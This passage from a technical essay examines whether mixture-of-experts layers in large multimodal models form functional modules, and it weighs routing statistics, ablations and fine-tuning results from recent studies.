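# Does conditional computation make large multimodal models modular, and what would modularity mean for interpretability?

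## Conditional computation, and the difference between sparse and modular

A large multimodal model is a neural network that takes in both images and text, and sometimes sound and video, and produces text or other output. It splits its input into tokens (word fragments for text, small patches for images), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, on every token. Many recent models instead use conditional computation, which means they run only part of the network on each token and choose that part based on the input. The best-known form is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, which contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses a few of them on each token.

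A network is *sparse* if it uses only a small part of its parameters on each token. It is *modular* if it consists of pieces that each have their own function and can be removed, used or explained separately. Designers build sparsity into the architecture, but whether modularity comes with it is an empirical question on which researchers disagree. The name "expert" suggests a division of labour, with one expert for arithmetic, another for Arabic and another for reading street signs in photographs, but the name isn't evidence that the work is divided this way. If it were, a researcher could study a large model piece by piece, and an engineer could delete the piece behind an unwanted ability without disturbing the rest.

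### Inside an MoE layer

Nearly all current large models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and each layer adds something to it. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}.$$

The running vector $r$ is the residual stream. The attention term carries information between positions, so the vector at a word's position can include information from an earlier word or a patch of the image. The feed-forward term processes each position separately.

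An MoE layer replaces only the feed-forward term. In the usual design, every token still goes through the same attention weights, and every expert reads from and writes to the same residual stream. Two experts that never process the same token are therefore still not isolated from each other. Attention can carry one expert's output to a position where the other is active, and all later layers read the sum of what has been written to the stream. Any claim that an MoE model is modular therefore applies only to part of the model, because a large part is shared.

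The layer itself does four things with a token's vector $x$. The router, a learned matrix $W_r$, gives every expert a score, $h(x) = W_r x$. A function called the softmax turns the $N$ scores, $h_1(x)$ to $h_N(x)$, into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp h_i(x)}{\exp h_1(x) + \dots + \exp h_N(x)}.$$

The layer then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest values, a set $\mathcal{T}(x)$, and does not compute the others. It adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, each weighted by its $p_i$. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes this method and then reduces $k$ to its minimum, $k = 1$.

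Many newer models add shared experts, which every token uses whatever the router decides. With $n_s$ shared experts $S_j$ beside the routed experts $E_i$, the output has the form that Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give it:

$$y(x) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(x)} p_i(x)\, E_i(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{n_s} S_j(x).$$

Suppose a layer has four routed experts and $k = 2$, and the router scores a token 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs the first two experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24, and adds them. Those weights sum to 0.88 because the rest of the probability was assigned to experts that did not run. Many recent models rescale the weights to sum to one (here 0.73 and 0.27). ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, explain that without rescaling, a token with similar scores for many experts would get a weak output only because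 its probability was divided among them. The router chooses experts separately for each token at each MoE layer, so the same word can take different paths in different sentences.

According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the shared experts hold the knowledge that all contexts need, so that each routed expert doesn't have to store its own copy. Computation per token stays constant because each token uses one fewer routed expert for every shared expert the designers add. If this works as intended, the routed experts are freer to differ from one another, but the shared experts become one more part of the model that every skill uses.

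### Why designers use them

Fedus and his co-authors used sparse layers to increase the number of parameters while keeping the arithmetic per token constant, because they hypothesised that parameter count matters in its own right. They reported up to seven times faster pre-training with the same computing resources. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) had already introduced the sparsely gated layer as a form of conditional computation in pre-transformer language models. It also claimed that the layer's experts tend to specialise by syntax and meaning.

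*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) compares dense and MoE models by their perplexity on Reddit discussions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A dense model with 222 million parameters scored 24.90, while an MoE version with 751 million parameters and about the same computation per token scored 23.65. A deeper dense model with 755 million parameters scored 22.72, but it had to use all of those parameters on every token. MoE layers therefore improve quality for a given amount of computation, but they use parameters rather inefficiently, and the idle experts still take up memory.

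Reducing compute doesn't require experts to have separate functions. An engineer with that goal can accept any division of tokens among experts that lowers the prediction error, even one that people can't understand.

### Load balancing

Without correction, a router tends to degrade its layer by overusing a few experts. Some experts perform slightly better early in training, so the router sends them more tokens, they improve further, and the rest receive too little training to catch up. ElKady and colleagues describe the end state as a model with 128 experts that effectively uses a handful. In Roller's Reddit experiments, the MoE model with no correction scored 24.80, hardly better than the much smaller dense model.

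The standard correction is load balancing, a training pressure that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. Fedus and his co-authors add this term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives to expert $i$ over the same batch. If both are uniform, each equals $1/N$ and the sum times $N$ is 1. If every token goes to one expert with probability 1, the sum times $N$ is $N$. The fractions $f_i$ have no gradient because they come from a hard choice, but the $P_i$ are differentiable, and the gradient with respect to $P_i$ is $\alpha N f_i$. Training therefore lowers the router's probability most strongly for the expert that receives the most tokens. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect, and Fedus and his co-authors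 chose 0.01.

When the balancing term moves a token away from a crowded expert, the token may go to one that suits it less well. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still describes the balancing loss as a standard remedy, but warns that it can harm the main task when its gradients conflict with specialisation.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, took the pressure out of the loss altogether. They add a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score and select the experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the router's own score. The weight on a selected expert's output remains $s_i$, so the bias affects which experts run and nothing else. After each batch the biases move by a simple rule,

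$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i),$$

where $c_i$ counts the tokens that expert $i$ received, $\bar{c}$ is the average count, and $u$ is a small step such as 0.001. An overloaded expert becomes a little harder to select, an idle one a little easier. The bias is "learned" only in the sense that it changes during training; it follows the traffic, and no gradient touches it. In their model with one billion parameters, perplexity went from 9.56 with the balancing loss to 9.50 with the bias. The busiest expert's excess over the average load fell from 72% to 4%. The gain in quality is small and the gain in evenness large.

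Either way, load balancing pushes towards even traffic, which is compatible with any division of labour or none. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the language-modelling loss scores only the route a token took, so training never compares it with the alternatives, and that load balancing depends only on aggregate counts. Neither part of the objective refers to skills, subjects or modalities. The objective therefore does not require a clean division, though one may still emerge as a by-product. There is evidence, for instance, that balancing helps to create vision-exclusive experts, which image tokens use often and text tokens almost never.

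### Which multimodal models have MoE layers

Many large multimodal models use conditional computation in the form of mixture-of-experts layers. In *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) survey the literature up to October 2026 and sort the large models by where the image data enters. DeepSeek-VL2, Kimi K2.5, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V keep a separate vision encoder, a network that turns the picture into vectors, and put the experts in the language model that follows it. Qwen3.5 and Llama 4 fuse text and images early. ERNIE 5.0, whose router does not use a token's modality, trains on text, images, video and audio under one objective. Qwen3-Omni, which also handles speech, has 128 experts in each of the 48 layers of its main component.

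Less public information is available about other models. According to the survey, the descriptions of Mistral Large 3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro give less detail about how expert behaviour depends on modality. Gemini 1.5 uses MoE layers, but Google has not disclosed how its experts are organised. The survey's catalogue of large multimodal MoE models includes none from OpenAI or Anthropic, though this is not evidence that their models are dense. Yoon and colleagues analysed GPT-OSS-20B, an MoE model whose weights OpenAI has released, but it is a text model, so their results don't establish anything about the company's multimodal flagships.

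A researcher needs a model's weights to count where its router sends tokens, or to remove an expert and see what breaks. Nearly everything outsiders can establish about modularity in MoE models therefore comes from open models, and applying it to closed ones is a guess.

### What a module would have to be

The idea that a complex system might divide into parts is much older than neural networks of this size. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave it an influential form, the nearly decomposable system. The University of Colorado's *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on the essay, defines this as a system whose subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. Simon's example, as Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* recounts it, is heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building. In such a system, each part can behave independently over a short time,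 and in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate. An analyst can therefore study one part without tracing its every connection to the rest.

Simon's criterion concerns how strongly parts interact, not what they do, so a network could meet it by dividing into weakly connected clusters that match no identifiable ability. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) made this criticism of earlier work that had found clusters in networks from their wiring or activation statistics. They proposed defining a module by its function, as a subset of the weights responsible for a specific task.

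Their method freezes the weights of a trained network and attaches an on-off switch to each one. It then trains the switches on one subtask, with a penalty for leaving switches on. The weights that stay on are the candidate module. In one experiment, a network had to output two separate sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, and the method searched for the weights behind the first. With only those weights left, a small feed-forward network still got the first sum right every time, but its accuracy on the second fell to 1%. With those weights removed and all others restored, accuracy on the first sum fell to 20% while the second stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, the same removal left accuracy at 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second.

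Both modules do addition, which is odd for what looks like a model case of modularity. The network learned addition twice, once for each pair of inputs, when it could have learned it once and used it for both. Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are located than on how similar the operations are. In multimodal models, image and text tokens also arrive from different places, so two groups of experts could be cleanly separable and still do much the same work on different inputs.

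We can draw three properties that a piece of a network may have from this line of work. They are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute over MoE models comes from confusing them. Let $G$ be a group of experts and $s$ a skill, meaning an ability that we can test on its own, such as arithmetic or reading text in an image.

Specialised use means that the router sends some kinds of input to $G$ much more often than others. A researcher can establish this by counting how often $G$ receives each kind, without intervening on the model.

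Selective necessity means that removing $G$ harms its own function and largely spares the others. Testing for it requires an ablation, which removes or silences a part of the model to see what the model can no longer do. If $A_s$ is the full model's accuracy on skill $s$ and $A_s^{-G}$ is its accuracy after the removal, the loss $A_s - A_s^{-G}$ must be large for the skill that supposedly belongs to $G$ and small for the rest. The loss on other skills must be small because a part whose removal ruins every skill is important but isn't a module for any particular one.

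Sufficiency means that $G$, together with the shared parts of the model, can do its job without the other routed experts. To test this, we remove every routed expert outside $G$ and check whether accuracy on $s$ stays close to $A_s$. Sufficiency matters to engineers who want to load only part of a model into memory. It is close to what Wang and colleagues mean by modularity in their work on EMO, where expert subsets should be usable alone and should also combine into a strong general model.

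Specialised use, necessity and sufficiency do not guarantee one another. Suppose the router sends nearly all arithmetic to one group of experts, but a second group has learned the same material. The first group's use is specialised, but the group is not necessary because the second can replace it. If a group instead performs an indispensable step of arithmetic but depends on other experts for the remaining steps, it is selectively necessary but not sufficient. Counts of how often the router selects each expert are the weakest evidence, because the router's choices need not match what the experts can do. Yoon and colleagues studied four MoE language models and found that, on the uncertain tokens that decide hard reasoning problems, the router failed to select better routes that consistently existed in the same frozen model and used the same amount of compute.

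### Sparse layers with no meaningful division of labour

Consider how little the sparsity of a layer pins down. In a layer with 128 experts of which 8 run on each token, every token uses one sixteenth of the experts. The number of different sets of 8 that the router could choose is

$$\binom{128}{8} \approx 1.43 \times 10^{12},$$

or about 1.43 trillion, and any single expert belongs to some 89 billion of them. Designers want this variety. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which argued for many small experts in place of a few large ones, does the same calculation for 64 experts with 8 active and gets 4,426,165,368 sets. Before the split, with 16 experts and 2 active, there would have been only 120.

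A layer with many possible sets of experts can still be modular. Its router might use only a few stable sets, one per skill, or it might mix experts so freely that each contributes to every skill. Either way, the layer would activate 8 of its 128 experts, so its sparsity alone doesn't show whether it is modular.

To save training time, developers often make an MoE model from a dense one by copying the dense feed-forward network into every expert slot and continuing training from there, a method known as upcycling. Zheng and colleagues mention several multimodal models that start this way and note that the copies may remain functionally similar. If the copies are exact, the layer is as sparse at conversion as it will ever be, but its experts are identical and there is no division of labour between them.

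Copies usually drift apart as training goes on. Hash routing shows that experts can be different, useful and well balanced without dividing the work by skill. Roller and colleagues replaced the learned router with a lookup table, fixed before training, that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. In the simplest version the assignment is random. With a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens and 64 experts, each expert gets about 125 unrelated tokens. Their results on the Reddit data, with one MoE layer of 64 experts and one expert per token, were as follows.

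| How the layer assigns tokens to experts | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No MoE layer (dense model, same computation) | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Fixed random table | 23.22 |
| Fixed table, similar tokens to the same expert | 23.90 |
| Fixed table, similar tokens to different experts | 23.17 |
| Fixed by position in the sequence | 25.07 |

The random table beat the learned router. A table that grouped similar tokens together, as one might want an expert to do, did worse than the random one, while a table that scattered similar tokens did as well as random. Roller and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity is most useful for making fine distinctions between similar tokens, which is easier if those tokens go to different weights. Assigning tokens by position, regardless of their content, did no better than the dense model (last row), so not every split helps.

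"Specialised use" means little until someone says what kinds of input are at issue. A hash-routed expert is perfectly specialised by vocabulary entry, since it receives its own 125 fragments every time they occur and never any others. But there is no reason to expect it to specialise by skill, because arithmetic, gossip and film reviews all draw on fragments from all over the table. For the same reason, removing one of these experts should do a little damage to every skill rather than selective damage to any one.

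Later results weaken the engineering case for fixed routing. Roller and colleagues themselves found that the learned router did better on another dataset with a vocabulary of some 268,000 words (31.76 against 32.32). *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that hash and fixed random routing raised perplexity by between 1.1 and 2.2 points in models of about 80 million parameters, though with a single training run each. *Self-Routing* (2026) found random routing substantially worse than a learned router in a GPT-2-sized setting. So a learned router probably does find something useful, at least in some settings. But the argument here doesn't depend on hashing performing better, because a layer that runs one expert in 64 is equally sparse whether a random table or a learned router chooses the expert.

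### Two invented networks

An invented example, with invented numbers, illustrates how one sparse network could be modular and another not. Networks A and B each have 16 experts per MoE layer and run 2 of them on each token. Each network correctly answers 90% of arithmetic questions and 85% of questions about text in images. In both, the experts fall into two groups of eight, P and Q. The router sends 80% of the tokens in arithmetic questions to P and 80% of the tokens in image-text questions to Q, so a chart of the routing would be the same for both networks.

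Now an experimenter removes one group at a time by preventing the router from choosing its experts, so each token goes to the best two remaining experts. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Network | Group removed | Lost on arithmetic | Lost on reading text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 62 | 3 |
| A | Q | 4 | 58 |
| B | P | 33 | 31 |
| B | Q | 30 | 35 |

Network A passes the selectivity test. Without P, it can barely do arithmetic but still reads text in images almost as well as before, and without Q the pattern reverses. Network B fails the test. Removing either group makes it miss about a third of the questions, but neither group matters more for one skill than for the other. The router in B selects P more often for arithmetic, but we can infer very little from this about what P is for.

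Testing removal in both directions is essential. If the experimenter had removed only P from network B and tested only arithmetic, the loss of 33 points would have looked like good evidence for an arithmetic module.

Because there are only two groups here, removing Q is the same as keeping only P. Network A's small loss of 4 points therefore also shows that P, with the shared parts, is close to sufficient for arithmetic. With more groups, selective necessity and sufficiency need separate experiments. If there were sixteen, for example, the network might still do arithmetic after losing any one of the groups other than P, because the remaining groups can compensate, but fail after losing all fifteen at once.

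Real multimodal models could resemble A, B or something in between, and researchers hold three views about them. The first is that modules appear without special training, because a router trained on images and text together will send different kinds of input to different experts, and those experts will develop separate functions. The second is that ordinary MoE models do not develop modules, because their routing is sparse but does not divide the work into functions that someone could remove or use separately. The third is that modules are possible but have to be trained in, for example by routing all the tokens of a document to experts from the same small pool.

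## The view that experts divide by modality on their own

The hope that a large model might learn to divide work among its own parts came before the evidence for it. In October 2021 Jeff Dean, then head of AI research at Google, proposed Pathways, a single model that would handle many tasks and several kinds of input. It would run only a small part of itself at a time and learn during training which parts suited which task. Pathways was still a plan, and Dean's proposal was not based on measurements of routing.

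*Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2022) reports some of the first such measurements on a model that takes in both images and text. LIMoE is a single transformer in which images and text share one pool of experts in each MoE layer. Each modality has its own input and output projections, but the router gets no label showing whether a token comes from an image or a caption. Training is contrastive. The model turns each image and caption into a single vector, and the loss falls as matching pairs move closer together relative to mismatched ones. The largest version has 5.6 billion parameters and 12 MoE layers with 32 experts each, and it runs one expert per token in each of those layers.

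Some experts came to process images, some text, and some both. Mustafa and colleagues looked at which image patches each expert received in a layer halfway up the largest model, and gave experts labels such as "plants", "eyes", "wheels", "words" and "door handles". The division by modality is better supported than these labels, which rest on example pictures that are useful for suggesting a hypothesis but not for testing it.

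### The extra losses in LIMoE

LIMoE trained badly under the ordinary balancing losses, and experts for a single modality emerged. Each expert can take only a fixed number of tokens per batch, and the layer drops the surplus. The batches held between 3 and 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens, so a router could send all the text to one expert, overflowing it, and spread the images over the others. The overall load would still look even. In one standard set-up, the router could come within 0.5% of the best possible value of a balancing loss while dropping every text token.

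Mustafa and colleagues added two losses, which they compute separately for each modality. Let $p(x_i)$ be the router's probabilities over the experts for token $i$, let $\bar p$ be their average over the $n$ tokens of one modality in the batch, and let $H$ be entropy, which is zero when all the probability sits on one expert and highest when it is uniform. The losses are

$$\Omega_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(p(x_i)\big), \qquad \Omega_{\text{global}} = \max\{0,\ \tau - H(\bar p)\}.$$

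The local loss makes the router assign each token to an expert with high confidence. Used alone, it also led the router to send all text tokens to the same expert, which the global loss penalises. With $\tau = \log 4$, the penalty is about 1.39 if all text goes to one expert and zero once text is spread evenly over four. Together the two losses gave stable routing. Among the many combinations of losses that Mustafa and colleagues tried, the best without the local text loss reached 53.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a photo classification test, and the best with it reached 56.2%.

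So LIMoE had some help in dividing its experts by modality. Both losses group the tokens by modality before computing anything, and the number of text experts came out near $e^{\tau}$ across the settings. By setting $\tau$, the engineers chose roughly how many experts text would get, but not which experts those would be or which words they would handle. Still, the division had already appeared without these losses, although it was unstable and the routing kept changing.

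A larger reservation is that LIMoE's task doesn't require it to combine images and text inside the network. The model encodes an image and its caption separately and compares the two final vectors, so no word can attend to an image patch. A model that answers questions about a picture has to combine the two modalities somewhere in the network.

### A model trained from scratch on both

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test in *Beyond Language Modeling*. Their model puts text and images into one sequence, predicts the next word, and generates images by diffusion, which removes noise step by step. Most multimodal models start from a trained language model, so any structure in them may be left over from it. The team ruled this out by training theirs from scratch on one trillion tokens, of which half were text, a quarter were video, and most of the rest were images paired with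 text.

These experiments also suggest why a router would separate the modalities. In a small version without MoE layers, Tong and colleagues replaced the single feed-forward network in each layer with two, one for text and one for images. The computation per token stayed the same, while perplexity on text fell from 15.93 to 15.13 and image generation improved slightly. Text and images evidently do better with some weights of their own. A router can produce the same gain by sending them to different experts, so gradient descent will tend to lead to that separation. This is the best argument for the view because it explains the separation as well as predicting it.

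For the routing analysis they used a model with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active, and 256 experts per layer, of which each token uses 16. They passed held-out text and images through it and computed, for each expert, its share of all the selections made for text, $R_{\text{text}}$, and its share of those made for images, $R_{\text{image}}$. Using shares corrects for unequal token counts. The specialisation score is

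$$S = \frac{R_{\text{text}} - R_{\text{image}}}{R_{\text{text}} + R_{\text{image}}}.$$

An expert counts as a text expert if $S$ is above 0.5, meaning its text share is more than three times its image share. It counts as a vision expert if $S$ is below −0.5, and as multimodal otherwise.

Most of the experts were text experts, with far fewer devoted to vision, even though a load-balancing loss encouraged even use. If every expert carried the same load, and text and image tokens were equally common, the scores in a layer would average zero. The large surplus of text experts therefore suggests that image tokens are concentrated in fewer, busier experts, and Tong and colleagues list uneven loads among the problems they have not solved. They relate the asymmetry to their scaling experiments, in which language gained more from extra parameters and vision more from extra data.

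Tong and colleagues' phrase "no human priors" is slightly too strong, because the model had a modality-specific expert built in. But that design choice can't explain how the router divided the other experts.

They also asked whether vision experts specialise further, and found almost no evidence that they do. The same experts handled image tokens from the noisiest stage of generation to the cleanest, with an expert's selection rate varying by only about 15% of its mean across ten noise levels. Captioning an image and generating one also used nearly the same experts, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the two sets of selection rates in the layers they plotted. But that correlation is weaker evidence than the noise-level result, because it includes the many text experts that both visual tasks presumably avoid. Two tasks that avoid the same experts will correlate strongly however they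 use the rest. A correlation among the vision experts alone would be a better test.

### Two clusters in Qwen3-VL

Separation also appears in models that companies have released for general use. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) fed 3,840 image patches and 3,840 text tokens to three such models and recorded what fraction of each expert's activations came from text. If experts did not specialize by modality, these fractions would cluster around 50%. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the distribution had two peaks. At the image peak, 462 experts had a text share of 0–5%, and at the text peak, 433 had a share of 60–65%. These counts cover only the peaks and are not the sizes of two cleanly separated groups. Gemma 4 also had two peaks, while Kimi-VL was closer to having one, which Marsili and colleagues attribute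 to its smaller number of experts.

They confirmed the two humps with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from the nearest single-peaked one. The statistic was 0.0136 with $p < 0.001$. Its maximum is 0.25, so the departure is statistically significant but not large. With thousands of experts in the sample, the test will detect even a modest second hump.

Specialisation in Qwen3-VL is also much stronger on the image side. An expert at the image peak almost never receives text, but one at the text peak still gets more than a third of its activations from images. *Beyond Language Modeling* counts an expert as a text expert only if its text share is above 75%, so the experts at Qwen3-VL's text peak would count as multimodal. Both results support separation, but the model in *Beyond Language Modeling* has many strongly specialised text experts, while Qwen3-VL's most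 specialised experts are on the image side.

The text came from text-only question sets, such as medical exams and school arithmetic, and the images came from other datasets, so differences in routing could reflect subject or context rather than modality. We can't tell from these counts whether words in a question about a photograph take a different route from words in a legal problem with no picture.

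### Input type against task

Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MoEMB*, compared how input type and task affect routing. They adapted Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to retrieval, so that it turns any input into one vector for searching. The model has 40 layers, each with 256 experts, and each token uses 8 of these plus a shared expert in every layer. They profiled its routing on ten categories of test that varied in both input type (photo, document page, video, text) and task. For each set of inputs, they made a histogram of how often the router chose each expert, then compared histograms using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets use the experts in identical proportions.

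The distance was hardly greater between different tasks with the same input type than between two samples of the same task, but it was about three times as large when the input type changed. The sample was only 16 inputs per category, but the difference appeared across the layers.

A scanned page reaches the model as an image, just as a photograph does, yet the router handled document pages differently from photos and videos, which it treated largely alike. So routing depended on something finer than modality. It might have been the presence of writing, or only the look of black marks on white. If it was the writing, some experts may specialize in reading, which is a skill. Cui and colleagues did not distinguish between the two possibilities.

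The experts' division by input type most likely dates from Qwen3.5's original training, although the paper describes it as emerging during the adaptation to retrieval. In the paper's ablation, freezing the router that came with Qwen3.5 gave a benchmark score of 70.38, and training it further gave 70.34, so the useful routing was already in place.

### Where in the network the separation lies

The two works that report how separation changes with depth seem to contradict each other.

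| | Tong and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | From scratch on text, images and video | Pretrained Qwen3.5, adapted to retrieval |
| Output | Text and images | One vector per input |
| Measure | Share of text, vision and multimodal experts | Distance between routing histograms, and number of single-modality experts |
| Early layers | Mostly text experts | Strong separation, with experts for both vision and text |
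| Late layers | More vision and multimodal experts | Separation fades, then briefly returns at the last layer |

Part of the conflict comes from the measures. The distance between two histograms depends on how much they overlap, not on how many experts each side has. A layer with 240 experts that receive only text and 16 that receive only images has the same distance as a layer split 128 to 128. So early layers can be strongly separated even when most of their experts handle text. And if the share of multimodal experts rises with depth, as Tong and colleagues found, the share devoted to a single modality must fall, which is what Cui and colleagues found with a similar cut-off. The two groups agree on the main point, that the modalities mix more in later layers.

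The remaining difference is that vision experts are scarce in early layers of one model and common in early layers of the other. The most plausible reason is that only one of the models generates images. Such a model must turn its late representations back into image content, and it may need vision experts near the end to do so. The retrieval model does not have to do this, and neither did the Qwen3.5 model it came from, which outputs text. This would also fit the brief return of separation at the last layer of Cui's model, if late layers specialise for whatever the model outputs. But the explanation is a guess, because nobody has trained the same architecture with and without image generation and compared the layers, and the two models also differ in their training data and history.

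### Specialised use, and nothing stronger

The findings agree across models with different makers, sizes and training objectives, some trained from scratch and some not. They are enough to establish specialised use by modality in many multimodal MoE models: the router sends images and text to experts in very different proportions, even though no one assigned the experts. When Mustafa and colleagues instead assigned separate pools of experts to images and text, they got about the same accuracy with more stable training, which suggests that the learned division wasn't far from a simple split by modality.

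The counts can't establish more than that, since the two invented networks in the previous section had identical routing charts even though only one was modular. The direct test would be to disable the vision-exclusive experts and see what the model can no longer do, but none of the four works described here reports such a test.

Two experiments in these four works address the question indirectly. In one, Mustafa and colleagues report that when LIMoE processes only images or only text, they can prune it down to the experts for that modality. This is the only evidence in the four works that a modality's experts are sufficient to process it. However, images and text never interact in LIMoE, so the result carries over poorly to a model that reads a chart and explains it.

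Cui and colleagues permanently removed half of the routed experts from their retrieval model, keeping those with the largest weighted outputs. The average score fell by 0.8 points, from 70.3 to 69.5, and no type of input lost more than a point. If a model can do without 128 of its 256 experts per layer, then receiving a distinctive mix of inputs is weak evidence that an expert matters to the model. The score fell by 0.5 points when each token used only the four highest-ranked of its eight experts, but by 6.6 points when it used four of the eight at random, so the router's ranking carries information about which experts are useful for a token. Neither experiment removed experts by modality, so neither tested whether the model needs its vision experts specifically for visual input.

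### Modality is not skill

If the stronger claims held for modality, a model would have one set of experts for images and another for text. Those would be two modules, each a large part of the network, and nobody could use them to find where the model does arithmetic or to remove its ability to use Arabic. The text experts might serve algebra, gossip and contract law alike, and the vision experts might serve every question about a picture. Two of the results above count against a finer division, since routing in Cui's model barely responded to the task and the vision experts in Tong's model didn't specialise by noise level.

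Marsili and colleagues argue that the division goes further, into subjects. They examined what the nearest neighbours of each router input vector had in common in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. Image patches with similar vectors tended to come from the same dataset, more than they shared a colour or a position in the picture. Text tokens with similar vectors tended to share a part of speech. By this measure, the models organise images by subject and text by grammar, so a single account of what experts do is unlikely to fit both.

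A tissue slide and a satellite photograph differ in texture as well as subject, so differences between datasets are only a rough stand-in for differences in meaning. Marsili and colleagues therefore compared 200 classes of object within a single dataset and found that classes closer in meaning shared more experts. The correlation between distance in meaning and expert overlap was −0.38, so distance in meaning accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in overlap.

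They then tried to identify an expert's subject from its weights alone, using a method called ExpertLens. Each expert has its own row in the router's matrix, and the better a token's vector aligns with that row, the more likely the token is to go to that expert. ExpertLens multiplies the row by the matrix that normally turns the model's final vectors into words, and takes the ten highest-scoring vocabulary entries. A language model then classifies whether each entry belongs to a subject, and ExpertLens assigns the expert to that subject if at least nine do. In Qwen3-VL, this picked out 2,768 experts for mathematics, 1,103 for medicine and 1,290 for remote sensing (satellite and aerial images). The labels are noisy, since the language model sometimes classed fragments such as "ly" and "ness" as medical. Even so, inputs from a subject mostly activated the matching experts more than other inputs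 did, though the effect was weakest for mathematical text.

As a practical test, Marsili and colleagues trained the model on the three subjects in turn, updating only the matching experts and the shared parts of the decoder. They compared this with training the whole model and with training the same number of randomly chosen experts. The percentage accuracy at the end of each stage was as follows.

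| What they trained | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 63.8 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| Experts chosen by ExpertLens | 64.6 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| Random experts, same number | 60.8 | 52.0 | 51.3 |

Fine-tuning only the chosen experts worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model and took a quarter of the training time on average. That is useful for engineers, but it is weak evidence of modules. Fine-tuning shows which parts of a model can conveniently learn something new, and a skill the model already has may depend on other parts. Outside mathematics, the chosen experts beat random ones by less than two points. The advantage was largest in mathematics, but in a second control there, random experts drawn only from outside the ExpertLens selection did as well as the selected ones. If the model's mathematical skill were concentrated in the selected experts, training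 only experts outside that selection should have worked worse.

The shared parts also mattered. In a separate comparison, training only the selected experts brought accuracy in mathematics to 52.2%. Training the router with them raised it to 63.4%, and also training the attention weights and the output layer raised it to 66.1%.

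## The view that routing is sparse without being modular

Marsili and colleagues' subject labels suggested that experts divide by subject as well as by modality. Three works from 2026 argue that the division by subject is mostly missing, and that the router's choices don't follow subjects closely enough to give mathematics one expert and law another. Their tests all used only text, so they aren't evidence against the split between images and text.

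### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that a router favours regardless of subject. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. They included a domain only if its routing patterns formed a cluster distinct from those of the other domains. All nine domains met this criterion, though they describe the cut-off only as "sufficiently high".

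The procedure treats each MoE layer separately. Wang, Xu and colleagues record the router's probability $p_i$ for every expert, chosen or not, at the last token of each question and average it over the questions $\mathcal{D}_\tau$ in a domain $\tau$:

$$c_{i,\tau} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_\tau|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_\tau} p_i(x).$$

They rank the experts by this number in each domain and keep those that reach the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of the nine), where $k$ is the number of experts that a token uses. They then compute the mean and variance of each remaining expert's rank across the domains. The standing committee consists of the experts that no other remaining expert beats on both measures.

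| Model | Routed experts per layer (used per token) | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight, by layer | Median share | Layers where the share passes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 (8) | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 28% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 (6) | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 42% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 40% | 5 of 48 |

These shares are large for so few experts. In OLMoE's eighth layer, two experts take 30% of the weight, where an even spread would give them 3%. But the committee takes the majority in only 15 of the 90 layers, although Wang, Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that it does so consistently. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is the most interesting case because a committee formed among its routed experts even though it has two shared experts meant to do the common work.

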